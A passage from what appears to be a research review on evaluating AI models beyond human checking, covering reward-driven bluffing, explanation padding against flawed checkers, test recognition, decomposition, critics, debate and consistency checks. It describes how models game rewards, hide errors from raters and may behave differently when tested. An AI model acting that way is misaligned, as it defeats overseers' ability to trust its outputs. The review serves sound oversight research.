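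Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions: four with Datalog, two with code models, and one with grade-school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with honesty collapsed to 20% or less. In six conditions they could bracket the value of *pr*/*b* at which runs stopped collapsing. Four of the brackets include 1, and the other two lie slightly below it. The bracket for both code models is wide, from 0.95 to 2.00, and each setting had only one run.

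#### Why the simple rule isn't enough

The run at 1.25 behaved oddly. The share of buggy programs called buggy fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps and then climbed to 39% by step 100. The correct programs caused the fall. On those, the verdict "correct" is right and earns *b*, so learning from them makes the model say "correct" more often everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition for a training step to increase honesty:

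*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ.

Here κ is the strength of the pull, and *p̃* is a version of the success rate that gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers. The pull fades as the model's verdicts on correct programs settle. For both code models, honesty should rise from the start only if *pr*/*b* is above about 2.1. Between 1 and 2.1, honesty falls at first, then recovers if the model is still making some honest attempts by then. A model trained on buggy programs alone at *pr*/*b* = 1.25 called 92% of them buggy by step 10, but by step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct.

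Raising the reward for honesty has a limit as well. As the model learns to call buggy programs buggy, it also mislabels more correct ones. At *pr*/*b* = 3, the main model called only 45% of correct programs correct and the other code model 52%, down from 80% and 74%. An evaluator who counted only undetected bugs would have rated this run the best of the set. The measured ceiling for *pr*/*b* is near 2.2, so almost no reward level makes honesty rise from the start without also causing the model to mislabel more correct programs.

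#### The random-pay control

To test whether the checker mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control on Datalog in which honest verdicts received the reward *r* at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. This made the expected reward at the start the same as with the real checker. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95, the share of honest verdicts on problems where the target didn't follow fell and then recovered in all four runs with the real checker, ending at 68–85%. In all four runs with random rewards, it ended at 1% or less.

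The real checker rewards only proofs that work, so the model got better at them, and *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. That lifted the ratio to about 1.07. Random rewards go to good and bad proofs alike, so they don't push the model to improve. Recovery depends on whether the model's attempts improve before they disappear, and close to the threshold the model may or may not recover. At 0.93, one of the two checked runs had recovered by step 100 and the other hadn't.

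A better starting point also helps. On a harder set of Datalog problems, first training the model with a reward only for valid proofs raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. The model then stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, at a reward level where the original model had fallen to between 4% and 15%.

#### What the collapsed models still represent

On the easier Datalog problems, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether a collapsed model had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart. They fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before training and left it unchanged. In ten collapsed models, when given one problem of each kind, the probe still put them in the right order 92–99% of the time.

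The model gave wrong answers while its activity still separated problems where the target followed from those where it didn't, which is evidence against inability. But with its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of the problems where the target didn't follow as ones where it did, because the scores had all shifted in the direction of the model's new answers. An evaluator would need some problems with known answers to reset the cutoff. Constructed tasks supply these, but real work at the limit of human knowledge may not. The probe wasn't tested on code.

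The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the reward was designed to reinforce bluffing. The experiments show how such a reward changes a model, but not how often real training rewards do the same.

### Training against flawed checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to explanations. Its tasks come from access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a software agent's actions. Each case has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to check them all and work out exactly which features explain a decision. The model states the decision and the reasons for it, and the true score rewards citing the right features without adding irrelevant ones.

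They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed checker, while the exact checker scored every output. The model's true score on new policies was 0.731 before training. Where there are two results, each comes from a separate run.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any set of reasons that is enough to fix the decision, however many extras it has | 0.667, 0.639 |
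| Rewards coverage of the true reasons, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
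| Another language model as judge | 0.865 |

The first two flawed checkers produced the pattern that the error-placement test is designed to detect. The model learned to add more irrelevant reasons, which are false claims that these checkers can't penalise. In the two runs with the first checker, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. The checker scored the first run's final explanations at 0.940, while their true score was 0.667.

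With the checker that looked only at the decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward. Checkers with random errors weakened learning, but those that ranked answers in nearly the right order did little harm, even when their scores were too low.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training by giving each checker pairs of prepared explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that ignored extra reasons preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did so 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

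They then repeated the work with different software, a second model and other settings. Compared with training on the exact score, the checker that ignored extra reasons did damage in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much smaller than the original 0.218, and none of their planned explanations accounted for the difference. The replication supports the direction of the effect, but a constructed task like this can't yet predict how large the effect will be in another model.

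### From constructed tasks to real ones

Arunkumar and colleagues also had the trained models explain decisions under real, publicly available policies. The model still padded its explanations. It cited 96.5% of the relevant features, but only 70.2% of the features it cited were relevant, which tied for the lowest precision of any version. But its combined score was the highest, at 0.779, so an evaluator who used only that score would have missed the low precision.

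Training on the real policies was less informative because they were too easy. Real decisions usually depended on one or two features, the starting model already scored 0.759, and even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 training steps had no effect. Here the constructed tasks were harder than the real ones. At the limit of a model's ability, evaluators are more likely to find that their constructed tasks are easier than the real ones.

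#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

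These scores measure whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Other researchers found that the abilities to recognise a test and to act on that recognition vary independently. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

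The error-placement test could be biased in either direction if the model recognises constructed tasks. If a model leaves errors in 20% of uncheckable claims in real work but leaves none in the 60% of constructed tasks it recognises, the evaluator would measure an error rate of 8%. A model might instead cheat more on tasks it takes for a game, because it thinks nothing depends on the result.

#### Easier tasks and harder ones

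Tasks whose answers the evaluator knows are usually easier than the real work, and in both shortcut benchmarks, models cheated more on harder tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold implies the same pattern. With *b* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.817, the ratio is 2.0 when the model finds a working input 73.5% of the time. If harder programs cut that to 35%, the same reward gives a ratio of 0.95 and favors bluffing. An evaluator who tested only the easy programs would have approved the reward.

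Evidence on how training generalises from easy to hard tasks is mixed. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They used the results of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six datasets, then sorted each dataset into ten levels. They trained seven models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between training and test levels grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than with no training.

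Kordi and colleagues also found that what people consider hard barely matches what is hard for models. In one set of mathematics problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. An evaluator therefore can't rely on human judgement to make constructed tasks as hard for models as real ones.

Their study measured accuracy, but the error-placement test depends on whether a habit of misplacing errors carries over. A habit might generalise better than a skill, as the padding did. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task whose results they can't evaluate. An evaluator can test generalisation only between tasks that have labels.

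The evaluator can construct tasks at several levels of difficulty, measure the signature at each, and check whether the results at the easier levels predict the result at the hardest. If the prediction is wrong, extrapolating to harder tasks would be unsafe. Even a correct prediction supports extrapolating only slightly beyond the hardest level.

Claims from real work that experts have settled offer a second check. In the earlier worked example, these claims gave a signature of 13 points, with an interval of about 1 to 25. A result of 16 points from matching constructed tasks would be consistent with that interval, but so would 3 or 23. The evaluator would need more labelled claims to narrow the interval before agreement meant much.

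#### Making the tasks look real

Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognize by starting from real work and changing as little as possible. Copying the length, tools, file layout and wording of real requests removes obvious clues, and altering a user's program is usually safer than inventing one. The text a model reads can also reveal that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated transcripts of real use as more realistic when Claude models had written them, and that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with another model didn't remove the effect. They recommend taking real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

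Mixing constructed tasks into real work also makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. Suppose one task in 100 is constructed, and a model flags 80% of constructed tasks and 20% of real ones as suspected tests. Only about 4% of the tasks it flags are tests. A model that behaved well on every task it flagged would have to behave well on a fifth of its real work too. Mixing doesn't help if the constructed tasks are obviously artificial, because a model could identify them with near certainty. An evaluator who mixes tasks into a live service must also keep planted errors from reaching users.

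Before relying on the tasks, the evaluator can train a classifier to separate them from real ones and revise them until the classifier fails. The model under test should serve as a second classifier, since it may notice things the first one misses. Its score depends on which questions the evaluator asks. Li and colleagues wrote or borrowed 20 questions about whether a transcript came from a test, then used a separate part of the data to choose up to five for each model. Asking every model the same questions could lower the measured score by as much as 0.08. With 200 tasks of each kind, a score of 0.5, which is chance, is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the evaluator can't rule out slight recognition.

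If the constructed tasks still contain clues that they are tests, the evaluator can sort them by the classifier's score for how test-like they are and calculate the signature separately for the most and least obvious. If errors in uncheckable claims are rarer in the obvious tasks, the model may be recognizing the tests and changing its behavior. Obvious tasks may also be easier, so the evaluator should check that the two groups have similar error rates when the model trains on the exact reward.

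## Splitting outputs into parts that raters can check

Decomposition lets evaluators examine a model's real work instead of its behavior on problems they constructed. They split each output into smaller claims or steps, and ordinary raters may be able to check some of these even when they can't judge the whole.

### Two sides within one output

Suppose a water company asks a model whether it can put off replacing a pumping station for five years, and the model writes a 40-step report. An ordinary rater can check 34 of the steps, which look up inspection records, convert units or add up costs. The other six apply a statistical model of pump wear that the rater can't judge. Because the recommendation depends on all 40 steps, the rater can't check it. With 100 such reports, an evaluator has 100 uncheckable recommendations and no checkable ones to compare them with. Splitting the reports into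 steps gives the evaluator 3,400 steps that raters can check and 600 that they can't.

The evaluator writes rules for what counts as one step and applies them to reports from both checkpoints. A person then checks whether each list of steps is complete, first by reading only the list and judging whether the steps are enough to reach the recommendation, then by searching the report for sentences that no step covers. To measure how reliable these checks are, the evaluator can delete a necessary step from some complete lists and count how often the person notices.

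Different raters grade different steps, so a persuasive introduction can't influence the grade for a calculation 20 steps later. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes a similar method for models, called factored decomposition, in which the model answers each subquestion in a new context. Each rater assumes the earlier steps are correct, because otherwise the evaluator would count one wrong figure near the start again in every step that uses it.

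Each join, meaning the inference from several steps to a conclusion, needs its own grade. To grade a join, a rater assumes that all the steps are true and decides whether the conclusion follows.

Finally, the evaluator needs true labels for the uncheckable steps. Experts may be able to supply these, since judging one step takes them less time than judging a whole report. The table shows invented results for 100 reports from each checkpoint, written in response to the same prompts.

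| Steps | Number | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 3,400 | 136 (4%) | 34 (1%) |
| Uncheckable | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| All | 4,000 | 166 (4.2%) | 94 (2.4%) |

The signature is 5 − (−3) = 8 points. Steps from the same report tend to go wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 95% interval is about 4 to 12 points.

Training reduces the average number of wrong steps per report from 1.7 to 0.9, but finding no mistakes in the 34 checkable steps is now weaker evidence that the whole report is correct. If errors are independent, a report with no mistakes in those steps has a 47% chance of a mistake in the other six, up from 26% before training.

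Both groups of steps come from the same reports, so the gap can't be due to differences between prompts, but it could still be due to the groups containing different kinds of steps.

### False alarms in long reports

Raters sometimes reject sound steps, and in a long report those mistakes add up. If raters wrongly reject a share *b* of sound steps, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they flag at least one step in a correct report of *n* steps is

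1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

If raters reject 2% of sound steps (*b* = 0.02), they would flag 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, of fully correct 40-step reports. Grading ten joins as well raises the figure to 64%, and grading only the 34 checkable steps lowers it to 50%.

Suppose the raters grade those 34 steps and catch 90% of the errors in them. They would flag about 95% of reports with one wrong checkable step. They would also flag 50% of reports whose only error is in the six steps they can't check, the same rate as for reports with no errors. A flag on a whole report therefore gives no information about errors in the uncheckable steps.

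A second rater helps if the two raters make mistakes independently. If the evaluator counts a step as wrong only when both reject it, such raters would wrongly reject 0.04% of sound steps and flag 1.6% of correct reports. They would also catch 81% of real errors instead of 90%. If the second rater repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, the two would still flag a third of correct reports.

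This problem affects the error-placement test less because the test uses error rates per step, which the evaluator can correct with controls. In the example, 1% of checkable steps are wrong after training. Raters who catch 90% of the wrong steps and reject 2% of the sound ones would reject about 2.9% of checkable steps. More than two-thirds of those rejections would be mistakes, but the correction used for expert re-grading recovers the true 1%.

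Mistaken rejections are a bigger problem in training. If raters independently reject 2% of correct steps, and a developer rewards a report only when they accept every step, a correct report with 40 steps is rewarded 45% of the time and one with ten steps 82% of the time. The model can therefore raise its reward by packing the same reasoning into fewer, larger steps, which are harder to check.

### Where errors can move

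Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to catch. The same argument applies to individual steps. In the pumping-station report, training could leave errors in the six steps about wear. Those errors would show up in the comparison if experts can label the steps.

Errors in how the parts fit together are easier to miss. Suppose a report accurately lists ten inspections that found no cracks in a station, and concludes that the station has none. If no inspector looked at the underwater section, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rater who checks the inspections one at a time would find nothing wrong.

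The model can also affect the split. It may leave out a consideration, such as the risk of flooding, so that no step contains the error. It may change the number of steps. In the example, the trained model makes 0.6 errors per report in six uncheckable steps, a rate of 10%. If it spread the same reasoning and errors over 24 uncheckable steps, the rate would be 2.5% and the signature would fall from 8 points to 0.5, although the reports would be no more accurate.

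An evaluator can guard against this by publishing errors per report next to errors per step. Whoever splits the reports also shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote them.

### People who judge one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if none of them saw all of it. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote both true and false claims about them, with at least 90% confidence that each claim was true or false as intended. For each claim, true or false, one expert built a tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and another added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

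The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 25 of them false. Without any argument, the judges did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and small changes to them altered this result a great deal. Under a less favourable setting, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

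Eight of those nine errors involved evidence that was missing from the argument. In one case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None showed that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

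The result also suggests that a 2% rate of false rejections is optimistic. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges' mistakes were independent, they would have to reject about 15% of sound steps to reject half of the true claims. At that rate they would flag 99.9% of correct 40-step reports. Judges rejected so many true claims partly because the experts built several of the trees badly.

The experts deliberately argued for false claims, so this was a test of errors meant to convince the judges. But they wrote the arguments by hand, and nobody trained a model on the judges' verdicts to find out which errors the judges would miss.

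### Help with splitting and finding faults

Programs split more cleanly than film reviews because a program can call smaller functions that each do one job. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recorded how quickly people repaired programs that models had split in various ways. They used these records as examples to show GPT-4 which splits helped, then had it rewrite its own faulty programs as smaller functions.

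Eleven expert programmers and 19 less experienced ones worked for 177 hours on programs for 30 problems. When the programs were split into parts, the share that experts fully repaired rose from 56.7% to 90%, and the share that the others fully repaired rose from 30% to 63.3%. The less experienced programmers reached a given level of quality in 12 minutes instead of 40. Splitting helped little on easy problems.

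When people guessed which of two splits would be more useful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator should therefore measure how well raters do with a split rather than pick one because it looks clear. Wen and colleagues also ran each rewritten program on test cases and discarded it if its outputs differed from the original's. An evaluator needs a similar check to make sure the split hasn't removed or added errors.

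Every program in the study was wrong, so the study measured repair rather than detection and couldn't measure false alarms. The errors were GPT-4's ordinary mistakes, and training hadn't selected them to escape notice. The method might help with errors that were selected that way, since the models trained in the earlier RLHF study wrote wrong programs with fewer helper functions. But if a program passes every test a rater can think of, splitting it doesn't give the rater a test that it fails.

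Another form of help is a critique, a written list of possible faults that a rater can confirm or dismiss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. The researchers had asked people to write some of the summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it (each figure has a standard error of about five points). The summary's author accepted a similar share of their objections as valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it), so the extra detections didn't come from approving every suggestion.

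This was a direct attempt to test errors meant to escape notice, though people wrote the errors one at a time and no model had been trained to get errors past the raters. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the flaws. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models got larger. A critic model may therefore have information about a flaw that its critique doesn't give the rater.

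OpenAI later tried critiques on computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. They checked that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. OpenAI then trained a new critic, mostly on these programs. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program.

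The researchers chose those bugs because they were hard for a model critic, not because people overlooked them. On a separate set of ChatGPT's natural errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But that set included only errors that an earlier rater had noticed, so all of them were errors a rater could find. Neither set shows how critics perform on errors that have survived training.

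The closest test used ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem in one of these answers, a reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers marked flawless. The two groups aren't directly comparable because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. Still, raters had approved real errors, and the critic helped reveal some of them. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training had made these errors more common.

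The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone, but more than contractors working without it. The programs were short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines, where the error is in how the steps fit together rather than in any one step.

The 2026 audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro used a similar arrangement on expert work. The errors they examined were made by people writing benchmarks, so neither audit tested errors that training had optimised to pass review. But the AI agents were weak at spotting over-lenient tests, which suggests that evaluators should measure the share of errors a critic catches separately for each kind of step.

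### Debate

A critic lists faults and leaves the rater to evaluate them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Debate also determines which parts of a decomposition the rater reads. One model splits its argument into parts, and the other picks the part it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with that part until what remains is small enough for the rater to judge.

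If each round halves the 40-step report, six rounds narrow it to a single step. The rater makes one judgement instead of 40, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct report falls from 55% to 2%. The opponent can also ask the model to break the six steps about wear into smaller steps that the rater might be able to check. The method depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw.

Experiments support debate in limited settings. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.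 Much of this work used questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read, so a quotation could settle many disputes. Because the models tried to persuade judges of wrong answers, these experiments test misleading arguments better than the repair study did. But the researchers assigned the models those answers, so the results don't show where a model would place errors after ordinary training.

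#### Arguments that nobody can fault

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error, with neither debater knowing where it is. The honest opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

Suppose the 40-step report has one such error and the opponent has to pick a step at random. If the rater accepts the report whenever the opponent misses the error, the rater will accept this false report 39 times out of 40. If the rater instead rejects a report whenever the opponent claims there is an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can get any long, correct report rejected by making the same claim. No rule for the rater solves both cases, because the two debates look alike.

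Rewarding a model for winning debates would tend to reinforce arguments whose errors the opponent can't locate, even if nobody intended that. The error-placement test could still look for this pattern by treating the steps that the opponent can fault as the checkable group, but only if the evaluator had true labels for the other steps.

#### The prover-estimator reply

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

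An estimator that knows only that one step in 40 is wrong can give each step a 97.5% probability of being correct. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%, so the conclusion looks unreliable. To win, the prover has to show that some of those estimates are wrong, which is hard if they are accurate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

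The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A 40-step chain in which every step must hold appears to fail this condition, since raising each step's probability from 97.5% to 100% raises the conclusion's from 36% to 100%. Arguments with several separate lines of support are more stable. The proof also assumes idealised debaters, and doesn't show that human judges would avoid misleading errors.

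### How many checks are enough

A rater's check of part of an argument can fail in two ways. A false claim may pass even when the rater does the check properly, or the rater may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues work out how both kinds of failure accumulate over a series of checks.

Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the rater carries out correctly, and *c* the smallest chance that the rater does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

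*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The rater rejects the claim after one failed check. If the rater accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the model adapts its answers.

Suppose a check catches half of all false claims (*q* = 0.5) and the rater carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Then *q̄* is 0.55, and the rater needs six passes. If the model answers every question properly, the rater will accept a true claim with a probability of at least 0.9⁶, or 53%. The rule behind this figure also gave the 55% of flagged reports. Adding checks makes the rater more likely to reject true claims as well as false ones.

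Several small, imperfect checks can be more reliable than one full check that takes the same effort. In one example, a rater has to check a claimed product of two large matrices. Multiplying them again is a perfect check if the rater makes no mistakes. Multiplying both sides by a random vector is much less work and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, five of these smaller checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. These figures depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how hard each check is for a person. If the full multiplication is assumed to be half as hard, it also meets the 5% limit.

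Random checks do badly when one bad step among many is enough to ruin the conclusion. If one of the 40 steps is wrong and the rater could check any of them, a randomly chosen step exposes the error one time in 40. If the rater carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, reaching an evidence value of 20 takes 121 passes, so reading all 40 steps would be quicker. If the error is in one of the six uncheckable steps, no check will expose it, so *q* is 1 and the evidence never rises however many checks pass.

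The limits have to hold for every strategy the model might use, including presenting accurate answers in a confusing way, so an average success rate from a test with ordinary answers isn't enough. The theory therefore covers errors optimised to escape notice only if someone can justify *q* and *c* for those errors. Zhang and colleagues offer no way to measure *q* and *c*, and they had no human participants.

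In simulations, a smaller model played the rater and could question the model that gave the answer. On GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 66.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's true initial answers and 14.9% of its false ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0% of the true answers and 32.1% of the false ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was true.

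In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. Haiku accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet had no training against Haiku, so a model that had learned which arguments Haiku accepts might persuade it more often.

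### When sound parts make a wrong whole

Even if raters checked every step without mistakes, they could still reach a wrong conclusion by combining the steps badly. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection to plans for using AI research to decide whether the next AI model is safe. Such a decision would rest on many papers, each with uncertainties connected to those in the others.

Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model isn't covertly pursuing its own goal. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence is strong. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, a fault in that theory would undermine all ten.

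Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the model is pursuing such a goal starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%, a hundred times higher. Each paper might be carefully done and state its uncertainty correctly, so a rater who graded them separately would find no errors, and the signature on the steps would be zero.

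Errors in different papers are likely to be more connected in AI research than in human research, because the agents share weights, training data and reward models. Reviewers also share biases. Some connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers even though no two papers' errors are correlated. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

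Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped to invent debate, argue that debate doesn't remove the difficulty because existing protocols assume that people can easily put the parts back together. They also point out that some parts will remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is to a model's behaviour elsewhere. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

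One remedy, which engineers can use in formal safety arguments, is to draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and calculate the combined probability from it. In the example, the network would include a node for the shared theory, and the combined probability would be 10% rather than 0.1%. The calculation accounts only for dependencies that someone has noticed.

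Relying on fewer papers would also make the connections simpler. An agent could pick out the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent write a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second one did. People could read the short set with more care. However, if all the original papers share a mistaken assumption, the first agent could get a perfect score by repeating it in the new studies. The benefit would be that a reader could notice the assumption more easily in a few papers than in hundreds.

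The other proposals would measure the problem. Researchers could test whether agents combine evidence correctly, using sets of connected events with known outcomes. They could also give non-experts tasks that contain connected evidence and that experts have already settled, and compare ways of helping the non-experts.

In another exercise, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors across a collection of papers, and a second team would search for them with AI help. The exercise should include errors in the connections between papers and in the assumptions they share, because checking each paper separately can miss both. An agent trained against the second team's verdicts would be a harder test than one only told to hide errors.

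## Looking for errors without any true labels

Some claims remain unsettled even after experts grade them, as 80 of the 200 sampled claims did in the worked example. An evaluator can't mark these claims right or wrong, but can compare them with each other, with a second model's answers, or with the verdicts of several checkers.

### Answers that can't all be right

Suppose a model gives a bridge a 30% chance of failing within ten years and a 20% chance of failing within twenty. A bridge that fails within ten years has also failed within twenty, so the twenty-year probability can't be lower. A rater can therefore tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing either true probability.

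*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea into a general method. A consistency check uses questions that are related in a known way, so that their true answers must also be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. People can see whether Leela wins, but can't reliably grade its evaluation of a single position, a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The checks come from the rules of chess. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the evaluation, and neither should exchanging the two players' positions. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change it either, and playing the move Leela recommends should change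 it very little. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

| Rule | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
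| Exchange the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one is wrong by 0.25 or more. Rotating or reflecting the chessboard exposed about 180 such cases. In a position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

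Increasing Leela's search from 400 steps to 3,200 reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced the random positions with ones that an algorithm bred to make Leela as inconsistent as possible. In the algorithm's first run, gaps over 0.75 were nine times as common as with random positions (0.09% against 0.01%). Gaps over 0.05 were rarer (8.9% against 15.0%) because the algorithm was optimizing for large failures. A violation rate therefore depends on how the evaluator searches for violations, and comparing two checkpoints requires the same questions and the same search for both.

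### What a count of violations proves

Suppose the 950 uncheckable claims from the earlier example form 475 pairs, and the two claims in each pair answer the same yes-or-no question, worded two ways. The two answers differ in 38 pairs. Each of those pairs contains one wrong answer, so at least 38 of the 950 answers (4%) are wrong.

This count holds only if no answer appears in more than one pair. If one answer appeared in all 38 violations, a single mistake could explain them all. Real reports rarely contain such pairs, so the evaluator would usually have to ask the model a follow-up question about each claim. The wrong answer might then be in the follow-up and not in the report.

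The 38 errors are a minimum because a pair whose answers are both wrong breaks no rule. The minimum can therefore rise while the actual number of errors falls, as in this invented case.

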